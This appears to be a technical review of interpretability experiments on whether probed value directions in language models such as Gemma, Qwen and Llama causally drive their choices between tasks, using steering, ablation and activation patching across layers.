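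### Raising one task and lowering the other

To find out whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues offered Gemma two tasks and steered both. At layer 23, they changed the activations *h* on the words of each task as follows:

steered task: *h* + *c* · *N* · *u*

other task: *h* − *c* · *N* · *u*

Here *u* is the probe's direction scaled to a length of 1, *N* is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and *c* is the strength. At a strength of 0.06, the change is 6% of the average length.

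As *c* went from −0.06 to 0.06, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no such effect. In the earlier post's version of this control, random directions changed the probability by an average of −0.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3.

This result is hard to reconcile with a value signal that follows from the choice, since changing such a signal should not affect the choice. The case is stronger for steering on the first task's words, because this happens before Gemma has read the second task and so cannot overwrite a finished choice. The argument is weaker for the second task's words, which Gemma processes after reading the first task. A separate analysis of steering on only the first task would be especially informative.

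The size of the effect is partly an exploratory finding. Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 using 50 pairs and then tested it on a set of 150, but two pairs appeared in both sets, and 38 of the 150 included a task from the first set. They also chose the maximum strength, 0.06, after seeing the results. Neither problem is likely to explain a change as large as the one from 0.01 to 0.99.

### Steering a single task

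Gilg and colleagues also steered one task at a time, because raising one task while lowering the other leaves it unclear which change altered the choice. The swing, their term for the difference between the strongest positive and negative steering, was 0.498, about half the swing from steering both tasks.

Either task in a pair can be the steered one, so without steering the average probability of choosing it is 0.5. Suppose a driving value decides every choice and a change of a given size reverses a fraction *s* of pairs. Raising a task's value makes no difference when the model already favours that task and reverses a fraction *s* of the remaining cases, so the probability becomes 0.5 + 0.5*s*. Lowering its value gives 0.5 − 0.5*s*, so the two effects should be the same size.

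The table compares this prediction with the results for the default Gemma. The last two columns give approximate figures derived from a swing of about 0.5 for every type of pair, a ceiling near 0.5 for benign pairs, and nearly symmetric effects for the other pairs.

| Change | Driving value | Post-choice value | Two benign tasks | At least one harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one task | Above 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.75 |
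| Lower one task | Below 0.5, by the same amount | 0.5 | Near 0 | About 0.25 |

The results for pairs with a harmful task match the prediction that value drives choice. The results for benign pairs match only half of it, because lowering a task's value changes Gemma's choice but raising it has little effect. So in the two-task result for benign pairs, if lowering the formula's value is enough to make Gemma choose the story, raising the story's value at the same time adds little.

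A simple comparison of values would not produce this asymmetry. If the story is worth 7 and the formula 4, either lowering the story's value by 4 or raising the formula's by 4 should reverse the choice, since each change makes the formula worth 1 more than the story.

One explanation is that benign tasks are already near the top of the scale, so pushing them higher has no effect on the layers that use the signal. Results for other personas (characters that a prompt tells the model to play) fit this explanation. When Gemma played an evil character who despises helpful work, raising the value of a benign task increased the probability of choosing it to above 0.7. That character presumably gives benign tasks low values, which leaves room to raise them.

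The direction might instead only mark tasks to avoid, without ranking the rest. Lowering a benign task's value would then mark it as one to avoid, while raising it would change nothing. The evil character already avoids benign tasks, so raising their value would remove the mark. Testing the benign tasks that the default Gemma likes least could help separate these explanations. Raising their value should make Gemma choose them more often if the problem is a ceiling on value, but not if the direction only marks tasks to avoid.

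### Splitting the results by the unsteered choice

Gilg and colleagues divide their results by type of pair and by persona, but not by the task that Gemma would have chosen without steering. If the value signal causes the choice, raising the value of the task Gemma would have rejected should have a large effect, while raising the value of the task it would have chosen anyway should have almost none. Their averages combine cases like these.

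For benign pairs, an average near 0.5 after raising one task's value could mean that the change had no effect. It could also mean that the model chose the weaker task more often when its value was raised, but chose the stronger task less often, by about the same amount, because the same push distorted it.

Pairs of one harmful and one benign task allow a partial test, because the default Gemma should nearly always choose the benign one. If it does, raising the benign task's value can hardly make Gemma choose it more often. To reach an average of 0.75, Gemma must then have chosen the harmful task about half the time when that task's value was raised, and the benign task only about half the time when that task's value was lowered. A value signal that causes choices should reverse the choice in these two cases. But a tendency to refuse could produce the same reversals, so the test would be more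 convincing with pairs of two benign tasks.

A full test would start by running each pair of tasks many times without steering, in both orders. Half of these runs would identify the leading task, and the other half would measure how often the model chooses it. Using the same runs for both would bias the results, because the choice rate of a task that led only by luck would fall back towards 0.5 in later runs, as if steering had lowered it. The researchers would then raise and lower the value of each task separately.

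Researchers should also record the smallest change in one task's value that reverses each choice. If the value drives the choice, this change should be larger when the tasks' fitted utilities are further apart. It should also be about the same size whether researchers lower the preferred task's value or raise the other's, except where the scale has a ceiling.

### Why an earlier experiment found a smaller effect

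The earlier post reports a much weaker result. It used 300 pairs of tasks in which Gemma chose each task between 20% and 80% of the time. Steering the value of one task up and the other down changed the probability of choosing the first by about 17%, and steering only one task had a smaller effect.

Close decisions should be the easiest to reverse, but the post notes that some of these borderline pairs may not have been close. If Gemma always picked the first task listed, each task would win half the time over the two orders, and the pair would count as borderline. Steering would then have had to overcome a tendency to pick the first task instead of a small difference in value.

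The earlier experiment used a probe from layer 31, and its effect peaked at a strength of 0.03. The later one worked at layer 23 with strengths up to 0.06. If the researchers had stopped at 17%, the same model would have seemed to use the signal only slightly. A weak or null result from one layer is therefore poor evidence that a signal has no influence.

### A more accurate probe that does not steer

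Gilg and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model from Alibaba. At the layer where the probe worked best, its predictions correlated at 0.946 with the utilities of new tasks, compared with 0.874 at the layer where they steered Gemma. But steering both tasks produced a swing of only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. Steering strengths up to 2, about 40 times the usual maximum, produced swings between 0.05 and 0.17 with no consistent trend.

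Qwen's signal may have no influence on its choices. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal, and argues that both reading and steering a signal is a stronger test than doing either alone. On this interpretation, Qwen's signal passed the reading part of the test but failed the steering part.

The experiment was too limited to establish that. It used ten pairs, which is enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at the layers tested, but could miss one like the 17% in the earlier post. It also sampled six layers, none between 25% and 50% of the way through the network, the range that contains Gemma's layer 23 (at about 37%).

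The network's design may also matter. Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that steering a single direction has weaker effects on large models of this kind, and that methods that account for the routing restore control. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction that controlled value judgements in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Steering can therefore work in at least one other Qwen model, although Lu and colleagues derived their direction from stated judgements rather than choices between tasks.

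Steering may also fail because of the direction used, since the best direction for reading a signal is not always the best one for changing it. Suppose one unit in a network carries value plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. A probe can recover the value perfectly by subtracting the second unit from the first. Steering along the probe's direction then raises the first unit and lowers the second by the same amount. If later layers respond to the sum of the two units, steering has no effect on the choice, even though the value in the first unit influences it.

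*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found that a linear probe perfectly separated two types of section heading in Llama-3.1-70B, one of which introduced code, but that the probe's direction was much less effective for steering than the average difference between the two sets of activations. When the model was steered against code with pushes of the same size, average tool use was 1.235 with the probe's direction and 0.235 with the average difference. A probe trained on shuffled labels gave 1.755. On Qwen, the average difference between activations for preferred and rejected tasks might also work better than the probe's direction.

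Han and colleagues list other untested explanations for failed steering. For example, the push may create an unnatural state, or the probe may miss part of what the model uses. A positive control would narrow the possibilities for Qwen by applying the same procedure to a direction already known to change its answers. If that direction also failed, the method would be at fault. If it worked and the preference direction still failed at every layer, the case that the preference signal is epiphenomenal would be much stronger.

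### Whether Gemma normally uses the direction

The success on Gemma shows that a push along the direction is enough to change a choice, but not that differences along that direction decide choices when nobody intervenes. Experiments that stimulate a brain region have the same limitation.

Gilg and colleagues removed the direction to test whether Gemma needs it. At each token, they replaced *h* with *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*, which leaves no activity along *u*. If this direction alone carried the values, every task would now have the same value, and choices should become random or follow habits such as picking the first task. Instead, Gemma made the same choice as before on 98–99% of pairs, even when the direction was removed at layer 23, where steering had its greatest effect.

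Removing a random direction reduced agreement more, to between 75% and 96%. The two removals may have taken away different amounts of activity, because the amount depends on how much of *h* lies along each direction. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so removing the value direction changes little, while a random direction may overlap with several that affect the choice. They also acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may not be enough.

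There is some evidence for redundancy. The researchers removed the direction from their recorded activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe predicted utilities almost as well on the topics it was trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on new topics. Gemma's activations therefore contain other information that predicts its preferences on those training topics, and Gemma may use that information when the main direction is missing.

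| Role of the direction | Pushing along it | Removing it |
|---|---|---|
| The only carrier of a driving value | Choices change | Choices become random or habitual |
| One of several carriers of a driving value | Choices change | Choices stay about the same |
| No normal role, but later layers respond to a strong push | Choices change | Choices stay about the same |
| Post-choice value | Choices stay the same | Choices stay the same |

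Gemma's results fit both the second and third rows, and these experiments cannot distinguish between the two. Results from silencing a brain region are similarly ambiguous when another region can take over its function.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found the reverse pattern on medical questions. Adding a fixed direction to a model's residual stream did not correct its errors, but erasing the decoded information reduced its performance by 3.6 percentage points. The two methods can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model uses a signal.

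To separate the second row from the third, researchers could use changes no larger than the differences between real tasks. The same medical study cites a proof that steering can put a model into states that no prompt would produce. The steering applied to Gemma was fairly strong. Gemma has 5,376 numbers per position, so the typical component of an activation vector along a random direction is 1/√5,376 of the vector's length, or about 1.4%. The strongest push was more than four times that size. Natural differences along the probe's direction could be larger or smaller than 1.4%, so researchers should measure the push in units of utility.

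*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a suitable method. It shifts the activations along the probe's weights until the probe gives the value it should give for a changed input, then compares the result with what happens when the input really changes. For a probe with weights *w* and prediction φ(*h*), the shift that makes the prediction equal a target *v* is

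*h* + ((*v* − φ(*h*)) / ‖*w*‖²) · *w*.

In Gemma, this could lower the story's predicted value from 7 to 4, the same as the formula's. If the direction carries the value that Gemma normally uses, the model should then choose about as it would between the formula and another task worth 4. If choices change only after a push far outside the natural range, the possibility in the third row of the table becomes more likely. But if other directions also carry the value, changing only one of them within the natural range might have only a partial effect.

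### Value or compliance

Steering can also work for the wrong reason, because a push along one direction is also a push along any direction that overlaps with it. If the preference direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a direction for obeying instructions, a 6% push along the preference direction is also a 1.8% push towards obeying instructions. The study of medical questions makes the general point that models store many features in overlapping directions, so steering one disturbs others. Tiwari and colleagues address this problem by starting with a probe direction that changes behaviour and asking whether the individual features closest to it are responsible.

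Gilg and colleagues argue that the vector's effect on Gemma depends on which task they steer. When the evil character had to choose between a harmful and a benign task, it picked the benign one if they steered that task upward. The obvious alternative explanation could be that the vector makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely, but that would have favoured the harmful task every time.

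They also moved the evil persona prompt to an earlier message, so that the final message contained only the choice. Steering both tasks still changed the probability of choosing the steered one from 0.099 to 0.901, compared with 0.059 to 0.941 when everything was in one message. They trained the probe without any persona prompt, but they acknowledge that a signal for compliance could have correlated with the default model's preferences.

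Gilg and colleagues' remaining evidence comes from personas trained into a model's weights, so the model had no persona prompt to follow. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B predicted the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. The result did not extend to a cruel character trained into Qwen. A probe trained on the ordinary Qwen correlated at −0.10 with that character's utilities, while a probe trained on the character itself reached 0.71. In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas", but in the current version they claim only that some preference information transfers.

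These replies answer the claim that the vector increases obedience to a persona. They are less effective against the idea that the vector marks a request as the one to carry out, or makes that request more prominent in the context. Strengthening such a mark on the story would make Gemma write the story, whatever character it was playing. Gilg and colleagues say their evidence does not rule out every explanation based on instruction-following or prominence.

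One result in the earlier post fits these explanations better than it fits an explanation based on value. When the model rated a single task instead of choosing between two, steering the words of the task had no noticeable effect on the rating. Steering at the start of the model's reply changed the rating from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". If the activations on a task's words carried its value, raising them should have improved the rating. But this experiment was done before the move to layer 23, and nobody has reported whether steering the task's words at that layer would change the ratings.

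Researchers could test the alternatives by asking the model which of two tasks to discard, a story or a formula, and then having it complete the other. If the direction carries value, raising the story along it should make Gemma discard the formula. If the direction only makes the story more prominent or more likely to appear next, Gemma should name the story and so discard it. This test would not separate value from a mark meaning "carry out this request", because both predict that Gemma would discard the formula. To separate those, researchers would also need choices between things that are not requests, such as the events that Mazeika and colleagues described.

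## Layer position: where value can be read and where changing it alters the choice

Gilg and colleagues could read Gemma's preference signal best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. By layer 32, changing the signal had lost most of its effect. This could mean that the value signal follows the choice, but that depends on which activations can affect which others.

### What one pass through the network allows

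Each layer's update to the residual stream has two parts. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, write the step from one layer to the next in essentially this form:

*x*(ℓ+1) = *x*(ℓ) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ),

where *x*(ℓ) is the stream entering layer ℓ at one token position. The attention term gathers information from the streams entering the same layer at this position and earlier ones. The MLP term, a small network of its own, works only on this position. Neither term uses anything from a higher layer or a later token.

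The table shows where changing the activations at layer 20 on the 50th token of a prompt can have an effect.

| Place | Can the change reach it? |
|---|---|
| Layer 30, token 50 | Yes, through the residual stream |
| Layer 30, token 80 | Yes, through attention |
| Layer 10, token 80 | No |
| Layer 30, token 40 | No |
| Any layer, after the model writes a token that the change altered | Yes, through the new token |

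The last row matters because each token the model writes becomes an input to the lowest layer at the next position. Once the model has written its choice, that choice can affect every layer at later positions.

Suppose Gemma's next word is fixed as "story" by layer 30, and the model first computes the story's value at layer 40. That value cannot have caused the word. It could still affect a later choice, because the model might write a sentence about how appealing the story is, which all its layers could then use. So if a model reasons in writing before it answers, a value computed in a late layer may still come before the final choice.

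This argument depends on the layer where the value first exists, which may be far below the layer where a probe reads it best. The residual stream entering layer 40 equals the stream entering layer 10 plus everything the layers in between have added. A value written by layer 10 is still part of that sum unless later layers cancel or obscure it, so a probe at layer 40 may be reading a value that was written much earlier. The lowest layer at which a probe succeeds does not reliably show where the value first exists either, because a linear probe can miss a value stored in a non-linear form and can succeed early by recognising topics instead of value.

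Layers show the order of a model's computation but not how long each step takes. People take longer over hard choices, but a standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers. In exploratory work, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models' outputs tend to become fixed at particular layers, largely regardless of how uncertain the models are. The order of computation also differs from the order of the text, because a low layer at the end of a prompt cannot depend on a higher layer at its beginning, as the third row of the table shows.

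### Reading and steering across Gemma's layers

Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of 20 layers, using activations at the end-of-turn marker that closes the user's message. The layer 2 probe's predictions already correlated with the utilities of new tasks at about 0.6. The correlation rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, peaked at 0.825 at layer 32 and then declined slowly.

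They also repeated the two-task steering at 20 layers, using the direction from each layer's own probe. The effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26. It rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at 23 and collapsed above 35.

These two curves come from different positions in the prompt, since the probe reads the end-of-turn marker and the push acts on the words of the tasks. Gemma starts its answer from the end of the prompt, so a signal on the task words can affect the choice only if attention carries it to later positions. Suppose this happens between layers 20 and 27. A push on the task words at layer 18 would then change what is carried over, but a push at layer 36 would come too late to have an effect unless later positions attend to those words again.

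The same collapse would occur if the signal on the task words were the only cause of the choice. The collapse indicates roughly when the information leaves those words, not that the signal in higher layers is false or that the choice never depended on it.

Steering below layer 17 must fail for another reason, because many layers remain above it. The probe directions from layers 2 to 17 are nearly at right angles to those from layer 29 upwards, and probes trained on early layers predict poorly from late activations. An early probe may detect words and topics that later layers use to compute a value. Steering along its direction would then barely change the value.

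### Swapping the state of the end-of-turn marker

To find out what the marker contributes, Gilg and colleagues used activation patching. They presented each of the 4,950 possible pairs from 100 tasks in both orders. For example, one prompt might list the story first and the formula second, while the other reverses them. The researchers copied the marker's activations from the second run into the first and checked whether Gemma's choice changed.

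Copying all layers at once changed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. The researchers then copied one layer at a time.

| Layer copied | Share of choices that changed |
|---|---|
| Up to 24 | Near zero |
| 25 to 27 | Rising |
| 28 to 34 | More than half |
| 35 and above | Near zero |

The wiring may explain both edges of the layer range where replacing the marker's state alters the choice. If researchers replace the state below layer 25, higher layers can collect the original information again from the unchanged task words. By layer 35, the positions after the marker have apparently already received the information. On this account, the information leaves the task words by about layer 26, stays at the marker from about layer 28 to 34, and then moves to the positions that produce the answer.

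The probe's best layer, 32, falls within the range where the marker's state affects the choice, which answers the objection that the probe's signal comes too late. But probes still predict utilities well at layers above 35, where the signal at the marker apparently can no longer change the choice. That later signal could be left over from a value that drove the choice, or it could be a value computed afterwards.

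Patching replaces everything at the marker, so it doesn't reveal which part of the state mattered. Gilg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the marker stores a finished choice, such as "take the second task". It could instead hold the value of the first task minus that of the second. That difference changes sign when the tasks swap order, so copying it would also reverse the choice.

Gilg and colleagues tried to separate two choice signals, one for the position of the preferred task and one for the task itself. In a smaller set of prompts, copying the marker's state changed 84% of choices. The figure was still 75% when the receiving prompt labelled the tasks 1 and 2 instead of A and B, but it fell to 31% when that prompt contained two unrelated tasks. They attribute 31 of the original 84 percentage points to position and the other 53 to the task's identity, and say the two signals agree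 when the original tasks are present.

That last step is hard to reconcile with the reversed order. If Gemma prefers the story, it chooses the second task in the run that supplies the activations. In the other prompt, a signal for position would make it choose the second task, which is the formula, while a signal for identity would make it choose the story. The two signals always lead to different choices, so they cannot both have contributed to the same reversal. The fall to 31% may instead mean that a signal for position has less influence when Gemma can also read two new tasks. The 31% is still evidence of a signal for position, because activations recorded with other tasks can only indicate a position.

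### A value that may arrive too late

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) uses layer position to argue that a model decides before it has processed a relevant value. Language models played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. On each turn, the prompt listed the available elements and the earlier attempts, and the model named two elements to combine.

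The researchers calculated two quantities for every element. Uncertainty is high for elements the player has seldom used:

*U* = √( log *T* / (*t* + 1) ),

where *T* is the total number of turns and *t* is how often the player has chosen the element. Empowerment estimates how many further discoveries an element will open up. The element "human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, and "alien" to only one. Over 500 turns, Llama-3.1-70B discovered 25 elements on average and people discovered 42. The model's choices depended on uncertainty but hardly at all on empowerment.

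To find out why, Pan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder at each layer. This small network re-describes activations in terms of units, few of which are meant to be active at once. The researchers applied each one to the model's activations for the available elements, then looked for the unit that best tracked each quantity. The table gives the layer where each relationship was strongest.

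| Quantity | Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 2 | 7 |
| Whether the model chooses the element | 1 | 15 |
| Empowerment | 72 | 22 |

From the order in the larger model, they infer that it may already have made its decision before it processes empowerment.

The result for layer 1 is weak evidence of a decision, because the network can do very little by then to compare dozens of elements against a history of attempts. The unit that predicts choices there may track how often the model has used each element, since the model tends to choose elements it has seldom tried. Empowerment peaks at layer 72, but a weaker or differently stored version could exist in much earlier layers.

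Pan and colleagues' own intervention counts against their inference. When they set the empowerment unit at layer 72 to zero, the larger model relied on empowerment even less. If the model had settled its choice before that layer, the intervention should have changed nothing. An indirect effect through the game's history doesn't avoid this problem, because the intervention would first have to change a choice that the model output. At least part of the signal must therefore be present early enough to affect the choice, since eight layers remain after layer 72.

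The smaller model fits the inference better. Its choice signal peaked at layer 15, before its empowerment signal peaked at layer 22, and removing the empowerment unit had little effect. But removing the unit would also have little effect in a model that barely uses empowerment, even if the signal peaked in an early layer. Removing the uncertainty unit from the larger model was uninformative because it made most turns invalid.

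Reasoning models did much better at the game, with 85 discoveries for DeepSeek-R1 and 177 for OpenAI's o1. This would be expected if Llama computes empowerment in layers too late to affect its choice, because a model that writes down its assessment makes it available to all layers at later positions. But these models also differ from Llama in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. A more direct test would add each element's empowerment to the prompt. If Llama then used it, lateness would remain a plausible explanation. If empowerment still didn't affect Llama's choices, the problem would be how the model weighs that value.

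### When the best layers for reading and steering differ

Two studies from 2026 found the same gap as in Gemma. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examined choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In Qwen3-4B, probes were most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%), but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, the strongest useful steering multiplied the relative odds of the long-term option by about 3.4.

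The decline above that layer was gradual. On the researchers' scale, the model scored 0.17 without steering, 1.39 with the same push at layer 22, and 1.14 with it at layer 23. Activations usually grow with depth, so unless the researchers rescaled the push at each layer, part of the decline may have occurred because the push was smaller relative to the activations.

Their patching results also show that the layers where steering works best can differ from the layers the decision depends on most. They patched individual components in 71 pairs of prompts. The four with the largest effects were the attention parts of layers 21 and 24 and the MLPs of layers 31 and 35. Both MLPs are above the best layer for reading value and far above the best layers for steering.

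Activations for short-term and long-term preferences overlapped heavily at the marker that closes the user's message, but had separated cleanly by the last token before the answer. The researchers interpret this as a preference forming at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, close to where patching changed Gemma's choices. But they sorted the activations by which option the model preferred, so the separation could reflect only the choice and not value.

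Probes on the same positions could also detect an unrelated quantity, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with about 95% accuracy from layer 19 to layer 31, so high accuracy is not specific to the preference.

The second study, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), gave models conflicting instructions. The system message, which a developer normally writes, might require an answer in a structured data format while the user asked for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of such conflicts.

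Probes on the last token of the prompt predicted which side of the conflict would win, with a best balanced accuracy of 0.97 at layer 26 of 32. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the two messages scored 0.80, so the relevant improvement is 17 percentage points, not the 47 above chance. The probes were trained to predict the outcome, so they detect a choice signal and may not reflect value at all.

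The researchers tested steering on four of the conflicts. They counted only well-formed answers because one setting seemed to raise compliance with the system message to 27.6%, while 98.3% of its answers were repetitive loops. The table compares directions at layer 12.

| Direction added at layer 12 | Share of well-formed answers that followed the system message |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| The direction that best separated the outcomes | 15.6% |
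| Average of four probes, one per conflict | 53.0% |

Comparing the best layer for reading with the best layer for steering can confuse the effect of the layer with the effect of the direction. The two steering directions in the table came from the same layer, but one was far more effective than the other. The method that separates outcomes best discounts directions in which activations vary a lot within each outcome, and a probe that cancels noise in this way can be good for reading but poor for steering. The results for layers 12 and 26 therefore don't necessarily mean that layer 12 is early enough for steering and layer 26 too late.

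Averaging may have helped by keeping what the four probes had in common. At a somewhat weaker setting, the average direction produced 39.5% compliance, while each probe alone produced between 11% and 26%. The average still failed in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction.

Dutta and colleagues found a similar mismatch within the attention layers, which are divided into parallel units called heads. They could predict from most heads whether a model would answer a mathematics problem correctly. But when they steered the heads that predicted this best, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 40.8% to 23.6%. They got better results when they chose heads by the predicted effect on the first word of the answer.

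### A layer comparison that separates value from choice

A stronger comparison would read value and intervene on it at the same layers and positions. For pairs of tasks such as the story and the formula, researchers would examine the words of each task, the end-of-turn marker and the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they would first test whether a probe can read the rejected task's value while the chosen task's value stays fixed.

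They would then make two interventions. One would replace the whole state at that layer and position with the state from a run that ended in the other choice. The other would change only the value, by a realistic difference in utility. The first intervention shows whether the second could have changed the choice.

| Replace the whole state | Change only the value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice reverses | Close choices reverse | A value there can drive the choice |
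| Choice reverses | Choice stays the same | The choice depends on something else there, or on other copies of the value |
| Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same | The place or layer is wrong, so the result says nothing about value |
| Choice stays the same | Choice reverses | The push may have created an unnatural state |

For Gemma, the most useful place to start would be the end-of-turn marker at layers 28 to 34, where replacing the whole state often reverses the choice. If changing the state only along the value direction also reversed close choices, and larger differences in utility required larger changes, the marker would probably hold a value that the choice depends on. If only replacing the whole state reversed the choice, the marker would more likely hold the choice itself.

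The second row is ambiguous because other directions may carry the same value. Researchers could resolve this by changing the choice and measuring whether the value changes. Copying the marker's state from a prompt with unrelated tasks sometimes makes Gemma switch its choice to the other position, and that state contains no information about what the story or the formula is worth. When Gemma switches from the story to the formula, researchers could read the values in higher layers at the prompt's last token.

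After the switch, a signal for the story's option value should stay at 7, while a signal for chosen value should fall from 7 to 4. The researchers would have caused the switch without changing either task's value, so a fall to 4 would show that the signal follows the choice. To guard against a side effect of the copied state, they could repeat the test by instructing Gemma to take the second task.
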